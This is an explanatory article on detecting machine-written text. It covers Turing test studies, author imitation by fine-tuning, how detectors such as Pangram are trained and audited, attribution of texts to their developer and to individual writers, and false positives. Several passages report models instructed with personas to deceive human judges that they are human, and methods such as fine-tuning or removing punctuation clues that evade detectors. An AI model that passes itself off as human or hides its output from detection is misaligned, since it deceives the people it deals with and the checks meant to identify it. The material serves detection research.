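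Training can also spread a style that no judge likes, if answers in that style are more often correct. Suppose that 10% of the answers on a web forum read like a textbook, and that 80% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the others. If rewards depend only on correctness, and training removes all the wrong answers, the textbook style rises from 10% to 18% of what remains. The same style could appear in every company's models, since they all learn from much the same web.

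Models also learn from one another. Xu and Zubiaga's instruction-following model learned by imitating example answers from text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI assistant, and other language models took the place of the human judges. Xu and Zubiaga suggest that this may be why the detectors recognised the model's text more easily.

The available evidence doesn't show how much each of these causes contributes. Companies rarely publish the details of their post-training, as Reinhart and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't vary one part of that training at a time in the leading assistants.

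#### Close to everyone, but less varied

One result seems to suggest the opposite. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) compared the grammar of language models with that of 12 New York Times writers. The human writers differed from each other more than any of them differed from a model, while the models differed very little from each other. The paper attributes this to a model's grammar being a kind of average of the grammar people use.

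Writing that matches the human average can still be easy to recognise if it varies too little. If people's essays average anywhere from 10 to 30 words per sentence, a source whose essays always average 20 stays within the human range, but its regularity becomes obvious after a few essays. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) allows for this by comparing a model's departure from human style with the ordinary difference between two consecutive passages of human text. It counts writing that is much more uniform than people's as a failure to simulate human language, even if the average is right.

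### Whether base models really pass as human

The high human scores for base models may simply reflect the detectors' training data. GPTZero and Pangram were trained on labelled samples of human and machine writing, and most machine writing in circulation comes from assistants. If the training data included little text from base models, the detectors might have learned to recognise the assistant style and label everything else human. Xu and colleagues think that current detectors respond mainly to the effects of post-training and to context. They leave open whether present methods could reliably identify text from a true base model.

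Reinhart and colleagues' results suggest that a base model's writing can be told from a person's, at least under favourable conditions. They trained separate classifiers for each model, using only Biber's features. The more flexible type of classifier was typically 93% to 98% accurate. A simpler type, which added up the evidence from each feature separately, did about as well on the assistants. Both types did worse on base models, but the simpler one fell further, to around 75% on the Llama base models. Base-model text therefore seems to differ from human text more in how features combine than in any single feature.

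Even the lower figure rules out a close match, because a classifier can be right 75% of the time on an equal mix of human and model text only if the total variation distance between them is at least 0.5. The base models had a 500-word sample to continue and still fell well short of an ideal model, whose text no detector could tell from a person's.

This may be partly because a base model is trained to predict the next word of human text, but when it generates a passage, it has to continue text it wrote itself. Each odd choice becomes part of the text it continues, and a repeated name makes further repetition more likely. A low average loss on human text doesn't guarantee that the model will recover from these errors.

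Base models also leave different traces in their writing than assistants do. Reinhart and colleagues tested their classifiers on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, an older assistant. Classifiers trained on text from other assistants did better than chance, but those trained on text from the Llama base models were right only 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A classifier meant to detect base-model text would need to be trained on such text, and ChatGPT's writing would be a poor substitute.

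Most teachers and editors probably see little base-model text, because a base model is a poor tool for writing an essay. It may answer a question with one short sentence or respond to a request with another request. A detector that recognises only the assistant style can therefore still be useful to them, but its "human" label may mean only that a text lacks that style.

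## Models told or trained to pass as human writers

Some people use language models specifically to mimic human writing. They include fraudsters who use chatbots to befriend strangers, people who fake public support for a cause with automated comments, and customers of "humanizing" services. Researchers have tested how well models pass as people, in both conversation and fiction, when told or trained to do so.

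### Turing's imitation game

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the place of one of them. Schnell points out that the proposal replaced thinking, a disputed inner property, with something an experiment could observe.

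In the version now usually called the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine, and both try to seem human. An interrogator who can't tell them apart will pick the machine as the human about half the time. The comparison makes the test harder for the machine. An interrogator who judged one participant at a time might call almost all of them human, and a machine could then do well without imitating people closely.

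### GPT-4.5 with and without a persona

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The median conversation had eight messages.

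The researchers told every language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they also gave it a persona, that of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the program for the human:

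| Program | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The 36% for GPT-4.5 does not reflect its default behaviour, because even without the persona it was instructed to pass as human. Jones and Bergen note that without such instructions, a model would fail simply by saying that it was an AI. The persona gave the model a way to follow an instruction it already had. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an article about the study, Bergen says that models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

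The 73% was also achieved with carefully chosen instructions. The researchers had tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and kept the combinations that worked best. A persona prompt written without such testing might do worse.

They later repeated the test with a 15-minute limit and new participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona, and interrogators took it for the human 59% of the time. Llama got 56% and ELIZA 17%. Llama had scored 65% with Prolific participants in the five-minute games, but the drop could be chance, since each condition had only about 150 games. The researchers didn't run GPT-5 without a persona, so we don't know whether it needed one.

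### Matching the judges' expectations

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If it had been indistinguishable from a person, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time. They would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every verdict. Interrogators noticed a difference between the model's messages and people's, but they took it as a sign that the writer was human.

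According to Jones and Bergen, this happens because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. A program can therefore beat a real person by fitting those ideas better than the person does. They add that people also differ in how well they fit, so one of any two human witnesses might regularly beat the other. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have matched the model if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

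A test in Finland shows how such ideas can mislead. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish than in English, because models have seen less Finnish text and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2. Of the judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were unsure. So few games can't rule out a modest ability to spot the model. If an unsure verdict counts as half right, the result is consistent with a true accuracy from about 35% to 68%.

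The judges also explained each of their 178 judgements along the way. In 23 of them, they cited colloquial language as a sign of a human writer. Of those 23 judgements, 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In one game, a judge took the model for the human after it left out a comma and used a casual verb form. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal history or relied on what they knew about chatbots' limits.

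In earlier games of this kind, where people tried to pass as members of a group they didn't belong to, wording was the most reliable clue, because outsiders usually get the group's way of talking slightly wrong. But ChatGPT could write casual Finnish, which the judges didn't expect. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was so that its own would be about the same length, which removed one possible clue.

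Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest instructions for a convincing imitator, rather than writing the persona themselves. It suggested avoiding several habits of AI assistants, so it could evidently describe the usual style well enough to depart from it. This weakens Bergen's suggestion that models need a person to tell them how to seem human, at least for a newer model that can plan first.

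Success still varies with the group a model imitates. Segersven had earlier helped run a Turing test among rock climbers. The model got the slang and the facts right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing.

### Detectors that read the same conversations

A detector may still easily recognise a model that fools people. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) used 557 of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. They gave detectors and language models both transcripts from each game and asked them to pick the conversation with the human witness. GPTZero, a detector, was right 89% of the time when it read only the witnesses' messages. Human judges, apparently the original interrogators, were right 55% of the time.

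The persona had little effect on GPTZero but a large effect on the other judges:

| Judge | Correct when the program had no persona | Correct when it had a persona |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

Hager and colleagues suggest that language models, like people, judge a conversation by its content and manner, which a persona can change. GPTZero responds to statistical patterns that the persona left largely unchanged. Those patterns are specific to language models, not common to all machines. GPTZero classified ELIZA correctly only 59% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5.5 identified it as a machine every time.

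GPTZero's results give a lower bound on how far apart the human and machine messages were. Half the witnesses were human, and GPTZero was right 77% of the time when it judged each conversation separately. By the earlier formula for the smallest possible error rate, the total variation distance (TV) must have been at least about 0.55. A model can therefore pass a Turing test without coming close to the distribution of human writing, if the people taking part don't use the differences that are there.

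These conditions favoured the detector. Choosing between two transcripts when exactly one has a human witness is easier than judging one text alone. The best judges were also newer than the language models in the games, and their developers may have trained them on text from those models.

### Asking another question

The detector did better than the interrogators, although an interrogator has an advantage in principle. Schnell observes that an interrogator can choose each question based on earlier answers, while a detector has to work with the words it receives. In his mathematical version, each questioning strategy produces one distribution of transcripts when the witness is human and another when it is a machine. The best strategy maximizes the total variation distance (TV) between them. A fixed list of questions is one of the available strategies, so being free to depart from it can't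 make the best result worse.

Suppose an interrogator asks where the witness grew up, and the machine is as likely as a person to name any given town. From that answer alone, the interrogator's best guess is wrong half the time. The interrogator then asks for an obscure fact about the town, which people know 20% of the time and the machine 80% of the time. The total variation distance (TV) is now 0.6, so the error rate falls to 20%. A list of questions fixed in advance couldn't have included this one, because it depends on the first answer.

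Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators didn't look for questions like this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Yet one of the best reasons for calling a witness human was that it didn't know something. The few interrogators who typed nonsense or tried to override the program's instructions were the most accurate, though they may simply have been more skilful than the rest.

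Interrogators couldn't pick out the models with a persona in 15-minute games either, even though these had nearly three times as many messages. A longer conversation provides more evidence only if the questions bring out a difference between the model and a person.

Schnell recalls Socrates' complaint, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that written words only repeat themselves when you ask what they mean. A teacher with a finished essay can still question the student, and Schnell suggests asking why they chose an example, or how the argument would change under a new assumption. This tests whether the student understands the essay, which may be what the teacher wants to know. It is weaker evidence of who wrote it, since a student who has studied a machine's essay carefully could explain it well, and a nervous student could explain their own badly.

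### Imitating one author

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave models a harder task than writing short, informal chat messages. The models had to write literary prose in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The researchers also hired 28 writers from leading American postgraduate creative writing programmes. For each author, three of these writers and the models wrote passages of up to 450 words from the same brief, which described the author's style and gave 20 sample excerpts.

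In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had only the brief. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. Nobody judged their own work. The table shows how often they preferred the machine's passage:

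| Readers and question | Brief only | Fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results mainly as odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio of 8.16 therefore means the machine's passage was chosen 74% of the time, not 89%, as it would if 8.16 were the simple odds. The percentages in the "brief only" column are converted from their ratios in the same way.

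Fine-tuning changed the detector results even more. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages written from the brief alone, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged 91% of the first group and none of the second. Pangram flagged none of the human passages. There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, so 3% is a single text, and the true rate could be as high as about 17%, which is still far below 97%. The figures apply to models from 2024 and the detectors available for the study, and a detector trained on text from fine-tuned models might do better.

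When the models were given only the brief, the writers tended to dislike the passages that Pangram scored as most machine-like. Clichés explained about 16% of that link before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. The general readers did not seem to mind the features that marked a passage as machine-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

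None of these readers had to say whether a machine had written a passage, so their preferences don't directly measure whether it passed as human. They compared the models' passages with those of other imitators, not with Atwood's or Rushdie's own writing. Those imitators had 20 excerpts from the researchers, while each fine-tuned model was trained on the author's complete works. The detector results are better evidence that fine-tuning removed the usual signs of an assistant's writing.

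In the University of Michigan interview *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon says the biggest surprise was how much the outcome depended on how the team used the models.

### Mimicry on request

Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its success at passing as human, though its weights stayed the same. Its weaker performance without the persona therefore can't have been the limit of what it could do. Post-training makes one style the default, but the model can still write in others when instructed to.

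Instructions alone don't make a model's writing fully human-like. The models from 2024 received 20 excerpts and a description of the author's style, and Pangram still recognised nearly all their passages as machine-written. Further training on human text changed that, much as further training on web pages made the Llama and Qwen assistants' writing look more human to detectors. Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4o something new or restored an ability that post-training had suppressed. The size of an author's collected works made almost no difference to the quality of the imitation. This suggests that the model had little to learn, though even the smallest collection may have been more than enough to teach it a new ability.

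The two methods also differ in what they imply about purpose. By Grzankowski and colleagues' test, giving an assistant a persona doesn't give it a new function, because nobody has reworked it for the job, just as nobody reworked WD-40 for rusty hinges. The researchers did rework the model they fine-tuned on Atwood's novels, as Play-Doh's manufacturer reworked its product, so that model's function is to write like Atwood, but the assistant it came from doesn't gain that function.

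Fine-tuning cost a median of only $81 per author, including the cost of generating enough raw text to fill a novel. Most people who want an essay won't fine-tune a model, but those who do will be the hardest to catch. Suppose that 90% of machine-written essays come from an ordinary assistant and 10% from a fine-tuned model, and that a detector catches 97% of the first group and 3% of the second, as Pangram did. It will catch about 88% of the essays overall, but more than three-quarters of those it misses will come from fine-tuned models.

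## Detectors tested on current models

Pangram, the detector that missed nearly all the passages from models fine-tuned on one author, is a neural network trained on labelled examples. Its developers have published much of their method, and researchers have since tested it on text from recent assistants.

### How developers train a detector

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe an early version of the detector that their company, Pangram Labs, sells. They started with about 28 million human-written documents, all from 2021 or earlier, so that very few could contain text from a language model. For machine-written examples, they had models write a "synthetic mirror" of a human document, on the same subject and of about the same length. Otherwise the detector might have learned to tell the two apart by subject or length. To mirror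 a four-star review of 120 words, for instance, they would ask for a four-star review of the same business in about 120 words. They also removed openings such as "Sure, here is an essay about", because the detector would otherwise have learned to look only for these.

Adding more random examples soon stopped helping. Accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 examples for each kind of writing, and even a million examples in total could not raise it above 98%. Most texts were so easy to classify that the network learned almost nothing from them. Emi and Spero therefore went looking for difficult ones:

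1. They trained a detector on a sample of human documents and their mirrors.
2. They ran it on the full pool of human documents and collected those it wrongly flagged.
3. They had models write mirrors of these documents, and added both the documents and the mirrors to the training set.
4. They trained the detector again, and repeated the process until it stopped improving.

Without the new mirrors, the detector could have learned that certain subjects always mean a human writer. It now had to distinguish a person's text that looked machine-written from a machine's text on the same subject. The false-positive rate on documents kept out of training fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. For email, a category excluded from training, the report gives a rate of 0% in one place and 0.8% in another.

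Perplexity-based detectors can misclassify famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence as machine-written, because language models easily predict text that was in their training data. A trained detector can learn to classify such texts as human, but it learns to recognize machine writing from examples its developers chose.

### Scores for partly edited text

Many texts are partly human-written and partly machine-written. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of messages about writing asked ChatGPT to modify the user's own text. If a model has reworded every sentence of a person's draft, nobody can sensibly label each word as human or machine. Thai and colleagues, most of whom work at Pangram Labs, trained a network to estimate how much the model changed.

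They had assistants edit human texts, using instructions that ranged from "Fix any mistakes" to "Make it more descriptive", and compared each result with the original. One of their measures of similarity is the share of phrases in the edited text that are close in meaning to a phrase in the original. If 80 of 100 phrases have a match, the similarity is 0.8 and the change is 0.2. Deleting a paragraph doesn't count as a change, because every remaining phrase still has a match.

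The detector, called EditLens, has to work without the original, X. It reads only the edited text, y, and learns to predict the change, Δ. The best possible prediction is the average change over all the originals that could lie behind that text:

best score for y = E[Δ(X, Y) | Y = y]

Suppose three-quarters of the texts with a certain kind of wording are untouched and the rest are rewrites with a change of 0.8. The best score for such a text is 0.2, which is also the best score for a text that a model is known to have edited lightly. A low score can therefore mean either light editing or a small chance of heavy editing.

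On the researchers' own test set, EditLens was 94% accurate at separating untouched human text from text that a model had edited or written, versus 81% for the version of Pangram then on sale. On another collection of edited texts, Pangram scored almost every text close to 0 or 1, while EditLens's scores rose with the amount of editing.

### General models as detectors

A detector may not need special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a document and a plain prompt asking who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. The models had no web access or sample texts for comparison. Ten models judged 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news and fiction. Co-author Bradley Emi works at Pangram Labs, which also gave the researchers credits for its service.

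Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts that a model had both planned and written. Carbon flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none. This difference is too small to establish which has the lower false-positive rate, since a detector that flagged none of these texts could still have a true rate of about 0.03%.

These rates imply a total variation distance of at least about 0.97 for texts like these, which average 751 words. That is well above the 0.89 needed to meet Sadasivan and colleagues' standard for plagiarism accusations.

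Desai and colleagues also tested 72 models on a sample of 860 documents. The table shows how often some of them, and Pangram, correctly identified who wrote the prose:

| Judge | Human ideas, human prose | Machine ideas, human prose | Machine ideas, machine prose | Human ideas, machine prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 96% | 99% | 80% |
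| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 100% | 97% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86% | 56% | 90% | 53% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100% | 96% | 97% | not scored |

The models did worst on human ideas in machine prose, a group that includes every human text a model had polished, however lightly. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, so some of these texts contained very little machine writing. The researchers didn't score Pangram on this group because it calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing.

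The public datasets might have been in the models' training data. To check this, Desai and colleagues tested the judges on 200 stories that people published or models generated after the judges' training cutoffs. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in the main collection. Claude Opus 5.5 also sometimes argued that a text must be human because it was older than language models, so the researchers tested whether models were relying on dates. When they changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, the leading models changed no more verdicts than when given the same prompt twice.

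The models had to explain their verdicts, and they tended to cite hedged claims as signs of machine prose and openly stated morals as signs of machine ideas. Fable 5.2 correctly judged that a person had written up a machine's idea for a fable about a lantern and a firefly. It cited the stock moral as evidence of a machine's idea and unidiomatic phrases, such as "mistook greatness with size", as evidence of a human writer. Such an explanation may not describe how the model reached its verdict, but a reader can check it against the text.

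### An outside audit and experienced readers

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an openly available one based on the language model RoBERTa. Jabarian and Imas, both University of Chicago researchers, declared no financial interest in the results. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four AI assistants write matching passages.

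Each detector scores text on its own scale, so the researchers compared them under the same cap on false positives. They adjusted each detector's threshold to meet the cap, then measured how much machine text it still caught. At a cap of 0.5%, a detector could wrongly flag at most nine of the 1,992 human passages. Only Pangram met this cap without losing accuracy. The RoBERTa detector, trained on GPT-2's output, was useless on news. Its AUROCs there were between 0.40 and 0.47, which means it rated human articles as more machine-like than machine articles slightly more than half the time.

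Pangram also still caught machine text after StealthGPT, a humanizing service, had rewritten it, while GPTZero and Originality.ai were easier to fool. According to the company's own figures, reported by The Decoder, the later Pangram 4 caught 98.83% of machine text from 13 such services.

Some people can recognise machine writing without a detector. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had readers judge 300 articles, and the majority vote of five people who often use ChatGPT for writing was wrong about only one. Practice may explain why they did so much better than the markers at Reading, though the markers also weren't told to look for machine writing. Jabarian and Imas point out that expert readers can't screen text in large quantities. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer also worked on the study by Desai and colleagues, so the two results don't come from independent groups.

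### Better writers and better judges

General models have become more accurate at judging who wrote the prose, whereas detection should have become harder if better models left fewer traces. Accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A judge that called everything human would have scored 50%. Across the 61 models with a score on a general index of capability, that score had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy at judging prose and ideas.

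Every model judged the same documents, so the rise shows that models got better at reading, not that machine text got easier to spot. Models could improve at reading and writing together. A direct test of the prediction would keep the detector the same while the models writing the text improved.

Older detectors have trouble with newer models. The RoBERTa detector failed on assistants released years after GPT-2. In Emi and Spero's tests of their competitors, GPTZero and Originality.ai did much worse on GPT-4, then the most capable model, than on weaker ones. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) took 100 abstracts of scientific papers from 2010 and had several models write counterparts. In March 2026, shortly after the release of GPT-5.4, Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of that model's abstracts fully human, although nobody had tried to disguise them. Pangram made no mistakes on the human abstracts.

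Pangram 3.3.2, released in May, did significantly better than the earlier version on GPT-5.4's abstracts, presumably because the company had trained it on that model's output. Retraining can't create a difference between human and machine text, so GPT-5.4's abstracts must already have differed from human ones in ways the earlier version missed. A detector may therefore fail on a new model's text for a few weeks or months even though that text can still be told from a person's.

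Detectors have so far kept up with new models when the requests are ordinary. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 297 passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts were as simple as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Pangram missed none of the passages, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 passages by human writers as AI-written, but Originality.ai flagged 19, including nearly 10% of the fiction.

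### Where detection gets weaker

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that a model leaves less consistent evidence when it edits a text than when it writes one. Even so, edited texts in that study contained "notably" 27 times as often as human texts, and "consequently" 21 times as often. None of the paper's 14 measures of style captures these words, but EditLens can use them because its input is the text itself. However, a writer can simply delete them.

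Short texts contain less evidence of whether a person or a model wrote them. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, all three commercial detectors almost perfectly separated human résumés, which averaged about 790 words, from machine-written ones. On restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the AUROC was 0.960 for GPTZero, 0.992 for Originality.ai and 0.998 for Pangram. The researchers considered GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for texts under 50 words, while Pangram did surprisingly well on them. Emi and Spero excluded machine texts under 50 words from their benchmark.

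Results for English may not carry over to other languages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that Pangram 4 detected 71% of the non-English machine texts in a benchmark, while an openly available detector detected only 36%. In Pangram's own 2024 tests, accuracy was 98% or more in seven languages, but the company had produced the machine texts with the same mirror method it used for training. Desai and colleagues reported very low false-positive rates only for English, because they excluded non-English human texts that might have been machine-translated. Translation can itself cause false positives. Pangram reported that version 3.3 was slightly more likely than before to flag human texts that had been run through Google Translate.

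False-positive rates also vary between detectors. The same study of web content checked for errors using 20,100 pages from a control period. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, and the open detector flagged 1,593, or about 8%. A general warning about AI detectors that is accurate for one product can therefore overstate another's error rate by a factor of hundreds.

Recent text is the hardest to test detectors on, because nobody knows for certain who wrote it. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 news articles published after the release of all the models they tested. The leading detectors flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram considered human. Carbon had the lowest rate, 0.5% of 812 articles, or about four. The flagged articles could be human writing misclassified as AI, or they could be the work of new language models that Pangram missed. Older human texts, on which detectors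 have their best false-positive rates, avoid this problem, but they can't show whether people have begun to pick up the style of the assistants they use.

### Base models and imitated authors

These tests hardly cover text from base models, which is especially likely to evade detection. Emi and Spero, Thai and colleagues, Jabarian and Imas, and Epoch AI all used post-trained models to generate their AI text. Desai and colleagues' main results don't include a separate figure for base models. The high detection rates therefore don't conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that Pangram classifies base-model text as human.

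Most of the tests also didn't ask models to imitate a particular writer. Jabarian and Imas told their assistants to follow the content and structure of each human passage, but not its language. Epoch AI did test imitation. It showed each model five passages by one of 99 authors and asked for a new piece in the same style. The table gives the share of these imitations that each detector missed:

| Detector | Fiction | Blogs | Scientific writing | All |
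|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1% | 4% | 25% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 2% | 6% | 24% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 5% | 19% | 29% | 18% |

Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Scientific writing may be the easiest kind to imitate because it is dense and full of nouns, like an AI assistant's usual prose. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower the overall miss rates to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

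Putting five sample passages in a prompt gave a model some chance of escaping detection, but much less than fine-tuning did in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Both results come from earlier versions of Pangram than the one Desai and colleagues tested.

### Recognising the developer

Assistants share habits that post-training appears to produce, but each company's assistants also have their own. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They asked other models to name the developer of each text, without giving them a list to choose from. Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For texts from the other eight developers, Fable 5.2 did best, at 35%, and Opus 5.5 was right for 20%.

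Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon misattributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Anthropic has accused the companies behind both models of training on Claude's output, which could pass on its style. The judges also found several of Claude's usual traits in these texts, such as dry wit, so they weren't just guessing a well-known name.

Naming the exact model was far harder. Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company instead. A judge can therefore recognise a text as machine-written, and even as Claude's, while knowing little or nothing about the particular model that wrote it.

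Some of the clues were in the punctuation. The judges associated Gemini with a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, and Claude with spaces around dashes. A word processor or a careful editor could remove these clues without changing a word. Other clues, such as Claude's tendency to end stories quietly or GPT's tendency to point out gaps in the evidence, would take more rewriting to remove.

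### Recognising the person

Models can also identify individual writers. Desai and colleagues used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Only one of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, handled the reviews. From a single review, Fable 5.2 named the right person 55% of the time, or 50% if the name had to match exactly. Someone guessing at random from a complete list of the 3,342 reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time.

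Some of this comes from content rather than style, since reviewers reveal what they work on and some cite their own papers. In a separate test on 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 named an author of 12% from topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. But wording matters too. When Argon rewrote a smaller set of private reviews to hide their authors' style while keeping the content, two judges' success rate fell from about 41% to about 15%.

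Success also depended on the model's familiarity with the person. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar, but correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by those it rated most familiar. On the discussion site Reddit, it correctly attributed 2% of comments by people who had not posted in that forum during the previous year, and 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts. The less active users may have equally distinctive styles, but the model has had less of their writing to learn from.

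These results show that Schnell's point about the variety of human writing also applies to individuals. People write in many different styles, some distinctive enough to identify the writer among thousands of people. A detector only needs to find habits that are much more common in assistants' writing than in people's, not a feature that all human styles share.

Knowing someone's style can also help a model to copy it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then asked it who had written them. It named the intended person from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 users whom it knew well and had recognised from their real comments, and for none of the 149 users whom it neither knew nor recognised.

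## Human writers mistaken for machines

The best current detectors almost never flag human writing as machine-written in tests, but detectors in wide use a few years ago did much worse. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven of them on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays, or about 56 each, according to Schnell. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

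### Predictable English

Liang and colleagues traced much of the problem to perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. Several early detectors relied on it, directly or indirectly, and treated low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. But someone writing in a second language may keep to common words and familiar constructions, which also lower perplexity. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

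The researchers then asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, and the average share flagged as machine-written fell to 11.6%, so the detectors were more likely to classify the essays as human-written after ChatGPT had edited them.

Changing a few words is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a 20-token sentence has an average loss of 4 bits per token, which is a perplexity of 16. ChatGPT replaces four ordinary words with rarer ones, raising the loss on each from 4 bits to 9. The average rises to 5 bits and the perplexity doubles to 32. A detector that flags everything with a perplexity below 20 would flag the original sentence but not the edited one.

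The same edit might now make a detector more likely to flag the text as machine-written. A detector trained on examples can learn which words assistants overuse, such as "notably", and an assistant asked for richer vocabulary may well add them.

Jiang and colleagues' detectors for Graduate Record Examination essays showed no such bias, though they also used perplexity, combined with other linguistic features. A detector built for one exam can learn how that exam's non-native candidates write. Liang and colleagues tested general products on essays from existing collections, so the two results are compatible. Low perplexity is evidence of machine writing, but its strength depends on who might have written the text.

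Later tests of at least one detector, Pangram, are more reassuring. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English writing. A school that uses a different detector can't rely on that result.

### How often a flag is right

In 2025, a teacher in Maryland lowered a student's grade after an AI detector flagged her writing about music. The student denied using AI and messaged the teacher to ask them to try a different detector. According to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025), she got no reply, and the teacher later said they never saw the message.

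To judge how likely it is that a flagged essay was written by a machine, a teacher needs to know the detector's two error rates and the share of all essays that machines write. Suppose 100 of 10,000 essays are machine-written and a detector catches 97 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 human essays. Only 97 of its 592 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

| False-positive rate | Human essays flagged, out of 9,900 | Flags that are right if 1% of essays are machine-written | Flags that are right if half are |
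|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 16% | 95% |
| 1% | 99 | 49% | 99% |
| 0.01% | About 1 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

In the first case, where the detector has a 5% error rate, a teacher who accused every flagged student would be wrong roughly five times in six. On English text, the best current detectors have done about as well as the one in the bottom row, so the old warning that most flags are false no longer applies to them in general. It still applies to a detector with an error rate of several per cent in a class where few students cheat.

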